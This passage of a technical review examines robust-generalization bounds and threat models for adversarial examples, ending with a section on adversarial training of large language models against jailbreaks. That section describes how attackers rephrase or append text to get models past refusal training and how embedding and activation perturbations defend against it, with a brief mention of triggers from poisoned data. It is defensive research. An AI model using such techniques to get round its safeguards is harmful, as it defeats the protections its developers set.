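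### Whether the bounds explain the gap

The explanation based on C fails because it compares values from two different bounds. For the ordinary gap, it uses the bound of Golowich and colleagues, which has C = B√L/√n. For the robust gap, it uses the paper's own bound, which has C = (B + ε)h√(L ln L)/√n. For VGG-19, where h is at least 3,072 because the input counts as a layer, the second value is more than 5,000 times the first. Almost none of that difference comes from the adversary, since the ratio would still be over 5,000 at ε = 0, where the two gaps are the same quantity. It mostly reflects the extra factor from covering the weights, which *Bridging the Gap* avoids. With matched bounds, C is about 3% larger for the robust gap than for the ordinary gap, while the measured gap is more than twice as large.

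The margin is a better candidate within the same bound. An image's robust margin can't exceed its clean margin, so the same network should have a larger norm ratio under attack than on clean images. Xiao and colleagues use a single norm ratio for both gaps, so their comparison can't show this effect.

Their papers are also inconsistent about C. The 2023 paper attributes the extra terms in earlier robust bounds to the proof methods, and *Bridging the Gap* likewise describes the complexity of standard and robust generalization as nearly identical. The 2026 journal version treats a larger C as inherent in adversarial training. The earlier reading is better supported, since a factor can't be inherent if a different proof removes it.

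The norm ratio remains a possible explanation, but the evidence for it is a correlation. The bounds exceed 10⁹ on CIFAR-10, which Xiao and colleagues name as their main limitation. Bounds that large don't limit the gap, and the theory doesn't require the network with the larger bound to have the larger gap. Multiplying norms over 19 layers also magnifies small differences. If every layer's norm is 6% larger, the product is about three times as large.

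The bounds also predict how the gap changes with sample size. For fixed weights and margins, they shrink as 1/√n, so five times as much data should divide the gap by about 2.2. On CIFAR-100, increasing the training set from 10,000 to 50,000 images cut the clean error of a standard VGG-16 from 74% to 37%, but the robust error of an adversarially trained one only from 88% to 81%. If these networks fitted their training images almost perfectly, as the CIFAR-10 networks did, the clean gap roughly followed the prediction, while the robust gap shrank only slightly. However, the norm ratio might have grown with the sample, and Xiao and colleagues consider CIFAR-100 too small to train these networks properly.

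*Concave Certificates* (2026) tests how the gap between training and test accuracy depends on network size. With 1,000 MNIST training images and ten runs for each radius, the gap did not grow sharply as convolutional networks became deeper or wider, although most norm-based bounds do. The gap was also larger for images of 196 pixels than for images of 3,136 pixels. Yin and colleagues had found the opposite for linear classifiers, so the effect of dimension they observed doesn't carry over to these networks.

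### The weight-decay test

A more direct test changes the weights while keeping adversarial training the same. Weight decay does this by shrinking the weights slightly at every update. Xiao and colleagues found that adversarially trained VGG-16 and VGG-19 networks had a smaller norm product and a narrower robust gap with weight decay than without it.

They then raised the weight decay in steps from 0.001 to 0.009. The norms fell steadily and the training error rose. The gap was narrowest between about 0.003 and 0.007. From 0.006 upwards the 5th-percentile margin was negative, so at least 5% of the training images were misclassified under attack. At 0.009 training and test error were both 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

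This supports a link between the weights and the gap, but a narrower gap did not mean a more robust network. Xiao and colleagues had found that a weight decay of 0.0005 gave the best robust accuracy, and every weight decay in this range is larger. The gap narrowed at least partly because the networks fit the training images less well, as with dropout and the S2O penalty.

The smallest weight norm Xiao and colleagues report for an adversarially trained network is 6.01 × 10¹², at a weight decay of 0.004, compared with 1.90 × 10¹² for standard training. They also state that the norms kept falling as weight decay rose to 0.009, so these figures are probably norm ratios, which stop being meaningful once the margin is negative. Either way, weight decay did not bring the adversarially trained networks down to the standard network's level. Xiao and colleagues suspect that networks with small weights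 cannot fit the adversarial training examples, but they say that confirming this would take much larger experiments.

### Stability of the training procedure

A rival account of the generalization gap is based on the training algorithm instead of the size of the weights. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the trained network's loss on any input, and a stable algorithm has a small generalization gap. Xing, Song and Cheng (2021) applied this idea to adversarial training, as did Xiao and various co-authors (2022, 2024). According to Xiao and colleagues, this work suggests that robust generalization may be poor because the worst-case loss isn't smooth.

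A loss that is smooth in the weights at every fixed input can still have a kink when an adversary chooses the input. Suppose the margin is wx', the loss is minus the margin, and the adversary can choose any x' in the ball [−1, 1]. The loss is linear in w at any fixed x', but the worst-case loss is |w|. Its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at w = 0, where the worst x' switches from one end of the ball to the other.

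Such a kink can make the weights of two almost identical training runs diverge. Suppose two samples differ in one example, and training has reached w = 0.01 on one and w = −0.01 on the other. A gradient step of size 0.1 on |w| moves the weights to −0.09 and 0.09, so the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.18. On the smooth loss w²/2, the same step would reduce the distance to 0.018.

Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, study decentralized training, in which several agents learn from their own data and share weights with their neighbours. Their bound on the generalization error grows with the strength of the perturbation and the number of training steps, as earlier single-agent bounds do, and their logistic regression experiments agree with it. The growth with training time is consistent with robust overfitting. A norm-based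 bound can reflect training time only through the network's weights and margins.

However, the theorem of Hosseini and colleagues assumes convex losses, so it doesn't cover networks like VGG-19. Existing results also make it hard to tell the two accounts apart, because stopping early reduces the number of steps but may also leave the network with smaller weights. Separating them would take an experiment that varies the length of training while holding the norm ratio fixed.

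## Perturbation sets other than a ball around the input

Nearly all the bounds so far assume an adversary who stays inside a norm ball. Well over fifty papers on defences had made the same assumption when Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, whether real attackers behave that way. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible and found none.

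### The threat-model objection

They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

| The attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | No convincing example |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | A pirated broadcast, cropped or refilmed to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine | A disguise that gets a banned person past a camera and a guard |
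| Any input that carries a required payload | Spam or malware |
| Any input at all | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone |

The norm ball fits the first row better than the others, but still fits it badly. If a white vertical stroke 20 pixels tall on a black background moved one pixel to the side, few people would notice, but 40 pixels would switch between black and white. The ℓ∞ distance between the two images would be 1, more than three times the usual MNIST radius of 0.3.

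Attackers also tend to pick the easiest method. Researchers often motivate the study of small perturbations with the example of a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier and needs no knowledge of machine learning.

An attacker who can submit any natural image can keep trying images until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training makes this easier if it lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues measured a fall in clean accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%, which would cut the average number of tries from about 13 to 5.

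Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, added a separate view. He argued that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers appear. If a share q of all inputs comes from attackers who stay inside the ball, a network's overall accuracy is

$$(1-q)\cdot\text{clean accuracy} + q\cdot\text{robust accuracy}$$

The adversarially trained network of Tsipras and colleagues has 41.9% robust accuracy. If their ordinary network fails on every attacked image, the adversarially trained one is more accurate overall once the share of images attacked, q, exceeds about 23%. Gilmer and colleagues give a break-even share of 7.1% for another defence.

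### What robustness in a ball implies elsewhere

The ball is practical because, as long as ε is too small to change the label, researchers can test a classifier on points outside the dataset without asking anyone to label them. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors intended the ball in 2014 as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems. But evaluation proved harder than expected, and by 2018 stronger attacks had shown that 18 proposed defences were less robust than their developers had reported.

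Robustness in a small ball is also necessary for security against an attacker who can make any content-preserving change. Such an attacker can make a tiny change, so the network's error rate against them is at least its robust error in the ball. Reducing the robust error in the ball lowers this bound but may not reduce the error rate against the attacker.

Gilmer and colleagues found this with the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had kept 89.3% accuracy under attacks inside the ball. They changed background pixels by any amount, but only those more than two pixels away from any bright part of the digit. The digits stayed legible, but accuracy fell to 0%. They also tried drawing a randomly oriented line across the image, which needed no access to the network's weights or training data. The median number of tries before an error was six. A larger ε wouldn't help, because a ball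 large enough to include these changes would also contain images of other digits.

A guarantee for one norm carries over to another only where the balls overlap. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 contains the ℓ2 ball of the same radius but no larger one. The usual ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10 is 16 times as large, so the guarantee doesn't cover most of that ball. A network might still be robust there, but Gilmer and colleagues cite work by Sharma and Chen in which the MNIST network failed under small perturbations in other metrics. Rotations, blur and fog can also take an image outside the ball, so robustness to them has to be tested separately.

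A set that replaces the ball should meet three conditions. It should be fixed before training, because the proofs compare two networks over the same set. Its points should share the original input's label, since otherwise the loss penalizes correct answers. It should also contain the inputs that attackers would use. The set of all content-preserving changes meets all three conditions, and Xiao and colleagues' theorem for general perturbation sets covers it. However, nobody has a formula for this set or a way to search all of it, so the training term of the bound cannot be computed.

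### Graphs

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds, and each node has a list of numbers called its features. In each layer of a message-passing network, every node combines its own features with values that its neighbours computed in the layer below. The last layer averages over the nodes and produces K class scores for the whole graph.

Liang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, bound the robust error of these networks. Their adversary may move the features of every node by up to ε in Euclidean distance and may also add or remove any edges. If Xᵢ is the feature list of node i and A is the set of edges, the robust margin of a graph G is

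$$RM(G,y)=\min\big\{M(G',y)\;:\;\|X'_i-X_i\|_2\le\varepsilon \text{ for every node } i,\;\; A' \text{ arbitrary}\big\}$$

For activations such as ReLU, which never increase distances, their theorem states that

$$R_0(f)\le\widehat R_\gamma(f)+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{L^2K(B+\varepsilon)^2s^2\|w\|^2+\ln\frac{n(L+1)}{\delta}}{\gamma^2n}}\right),\qquad s=M_1\big(M_2+M_2^2+\dots+M_2^{L-1}\big)$$

B is the largest norm of any node's feature vector, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. M₁ is the largest spectral norm among the matrices that multiply a node's own features, and M₂ is the largest among the other weight matrices. The theorem assumes that both are at least 1. With five layers and M₁ = 1, s is 4 if M₂ = 1 and 30 if M₂ = 2.

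The edges don't appear in the complexity term because the network scales its messages so that the matrix spreading them over the graph has spectral norm at most 1, whatever the edges are. Rewiring therefore affects the bound only through the training loss, which it can greatly increase. For example, ethanol and dimethyl ether consist of the same nine atoms and differ only in their bonds. If the features record only the type of each atom, the adversary can turn one molecule into the other. The perturbation set then contains graphs that should have different labels, so no classifier can be robust on both molecules. The set also leaves out some realistic attacks, such as adding fake accounts to a social network, because the number of nodes is fixed. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't distinguish between different changes to the edges, and suggest this as a topic for future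 work.

Their notation lets the set of permitted graphs depend on the network's weights. The comparison of two minima fails when the set depends on the weights, so the theorem must use the set of all graphs that meet the two conditions above.

The new bound has a factor of K, the number of classes, where an earlier robust bound for graph networks had h ln(Lh), with h the layer width and L the number of layers. With five layers of width 128 and two classes, the factor falls from 827 to 2, which would make the complexity term about 20 times smaller if nothing else changed. The new bound also drops a term that grew without limit as the spectral norm of any layer approached zero. Liang and colleagues get the factor K by using the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights. There are only K scores, so for any one graph at most K directions in each weight matrix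 affect them.

This step looks incomplete. The K directions differ from graph to graph, but the proof needs noise that is small enough for all graphs at once. With a linear score w·x, for example, only noise along x changes the score of a single input x, but across all inputs every direction matters. The proof also assumes that the scores change exactly linearly with the noise, which is only an approximation for a deep network. The earlier bound needs neither step, so its larger factor is safer to rely on.

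### Paraphrases

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel values can, because any change to a word replaces it with a different one. In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) measure how close texts are in meaning with a proxy model, which embeds each text as a list of numbers. The adversary may use any text whose proxy embedding is within ε of the original's. The classifier under attack, called the target, has its own embedding, separate from the proxy's.

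To analyse this set, they treat small changes of wording as if they were continuous. A change u moves the proxy embedding by about J_P u and the target embedding by about J_M u, where J_P and J_M are matrices of derivatives at the original text. The permitted changes are those with

$$\|J_P\,u\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

They form an ellipsoid, which is long in directions that hardly affect the proxy embedding and short in directions that affect it strongly. The classifier applies a linear function with weights w to the target embedding. To first order, its robust margin is

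$$RM(x,y)\approx M(x,y)-\varepsilon\sqrt{\Sigma_w(x)},\qquad \Sigma_w(x)=w^\top J_M\,(J_P^\top J_P)^{-1}J_M^\top w$$

This has the same form as the exact formula for linear classifiers, with a dual norm that changes from text to text.

Suppose there are two directions of change. The target embedding moves by 1 per unit of change in either, while the proxy embedding moves by 1 in the first direction and only 0.1 in the second. With ε = 0.1, the ellipse extends 0.1 in the first direction and 1 in the second. For w = (0.6, 0.8) and a margin of 0.9, the adversary can lower the margin by 0.80, to about 0.10. In a ball of radius 0.1, the adversary could lower it by only 0.10. If some direction moves the target embedding without moving the proxy, the margin can fall without limit. To prevent this in their experiments, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add a small constant to the diagonal of J_PᵀJ_P.

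They also define an attackability index, the largest value of Σ_w(x) over all w of length 1. For the linear approximation, the index gives a certificate that works for any such w, but the certificate can be loose. In the example the index is 100, which allows for a loss of 1.0, so the certificate fails even though the robust margin is positive.

Their margin bounds apply to the linear function on top of the embedding, with both embedding models fixed in advance. In one of them, the adversary adds a term of order

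$$\frac{\varepsilon W}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{T}{n}}$$

where W is the largest allowed length of w and T limits the trace of J_M(J_PᵀJ_P)⁻¹J_Mᵀ, which is 101 in the example. The short list of thresholds that simplified the bound for linear classifiers doesn't help here, because the penalty varies with the text. The bound also concerns the linear approximation, so an actual paraphrase might lower the margin further.

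Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on FinBERT, which classifies financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. They used 185 sentences that it classified correctly and generated paraphrases of each, keeping a median of 35. At the largest values of ε, the linear approximation predicted that an adversary could change the classification of about 97% of the sentences. Trying four paraphrases per sentence changed the classification for about 11% of the sentences, and trying all the paraphrases changed it for about 39%.

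The 39% may be too low, because a few dozen paraphrases cover little of the set. But the 97% isn't an upper limit. The approximation overstates how often predictions change, and it allows mixtures of paraphrases that correspond to no sentence. The attackability index was typically about 30 times Σ_w(x) in this experiment, so a certificate based on it would overestimate the loss of margin by a factor of more than five.

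Training the classifier doesn't change the proxy, so this set is fixed in advance. Whether the points in the set share a label depends on how good the proxy is. If the proxy puts "profit rose" close to "profit fell", the set contains sentences with opposite labels. The set also excludes any faithful paraphrase that the proxy places far from the original.

### Language models

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers try to get an answer anyway by rephrasing a request or adding text to it. Searching for wordings that work is slow because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens.

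Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoid this search during training. A language model first converts each token into an embedding. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), lets the adversary move the embedding of every token in a harmful request x by up to ε in ℓ2 distance. It uses gradient steps to look for the perturbation δ that makes a particular harmful answer y⁻ most likely. Training then minimizes the average of

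$$-\log p\big(y^+\mid E(x)+\delta\big)+\log p\big(y^-\mid E(x)+\delta\big)-\log p\big(y_u\mid x_u\big)$$

where E(x) is the list of embeddings and y⁺ is a refusal. The last term rewards normal answers y_u to harmless requests x_u, without which the model might learn to refuse everything. A variant called CAPO needs no harmless requests because its loss keeps the model close to the original one. The attack maximizes only the probability of y⁻, so even a perfect search might not find the point where the training loss is highest.

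They trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, setting ε between 5% and 10% of the average embedding length. To test whether the training also protected against text attacks, they ran three kinds on 40 harmful requests. They report much greater robustness, up to 100% in the best cases. Even if an attack failed on all 40 requests, its success rate on similar requests could be as high as 7.2%, at 95% confidence. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on text attacks, needed 299 times as much computation as CAT. The R2D2 model often refused harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, and the CAT and CAPO models did so much less.

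Even a proof that the model refuses throughout the embedding set would not cover these text attacks. Two perpendicular embeddings of average length are 1.41 average lengths apart, at least 14 times ε, so swapping one token for an unrelated one can easily leave the ball. Adding text changes the number of embeddings, which no perturbation in the set can do. Almost all the points in the set correspond to no text. The evidence for protection against text attacks is therefore experimental, and each new kind of attack has to be tested. *MixAT* (2025) treats rephrasings, token changes and embedding balls as separate sets and combines continuous and text attacks in training. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), this combination improves on CAT at a similar running time.

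Other methods perturb a model's activations, the values that its intermediate layers compute. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) credits this approach to Sheshadri and colleagues and to Casper and colleagues, both in 2024. If h computes the activations up to some layer and g computes the rest of the network, the basic objective is

$$\min_{g,h}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

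Casper and colleagues used an untargeted version, in which the attack raises the ordinary training loss instead of aiming for a particular harmful answer. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, this sometimes helped text-generating models forget triggers learned from poisoned training data.

A ball of activations has a fixed radius, but training can change the scale of the activations. Suppose a network multiplies all the activations in h by ten and the next layer divides them by ten. The model's response to every text stays the same, but the ball is now ten times smaller relative to the activations. Training can therefore reduce the worst-case loss without making the model safer on any text. The same could happen with CAT if training changed the embeddings, but not if they stay frozen.

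Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give the first theoretical explanation of why perturbing embeddings in training helps against attacks on the input itself. They study a transformer with one layer of linear attention. Its prompt contains solved examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) of a linear regression problem, followed by a new x whose y it has to predict. In training, an adversary moves each example's embedding Wxᵢ by up to ε, where W is the embedding matrix. In testing, the adversary instead changes the last few inputs xᵢ directly. Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the test error that shrinks as ε grows.

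The bound also depends on the singular values of W, the factors by which W stretches different directions, and is best when they are neither too large nor too small. One likely reason is that a ball of radius ε around the embedding covers input changes of up to ε/σ in a direction with singular value σ. If ε = 1 and the singular values are 4 and 0.5, the ball covers changes of up to 0.25 in the first direction and 2 in the second, so an adversary can leave the ball with a smaller change in the first direction. Fu and Wang therefore add the variance of the singular values to the CAT loss as a penalty. In tests on six language models and six attacks, they report a better balance between robustness and usefulness than with CAT alone.

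Their theory lets the inputs vary continuously and keeps the number of examples fixed, so it doesn't explain protection against replaced or added tokens. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Fu and colleagues found theoretical and experimental evidence in 2025 that training on added strings of one length protects against added strings whose length grows as the square of the training length.
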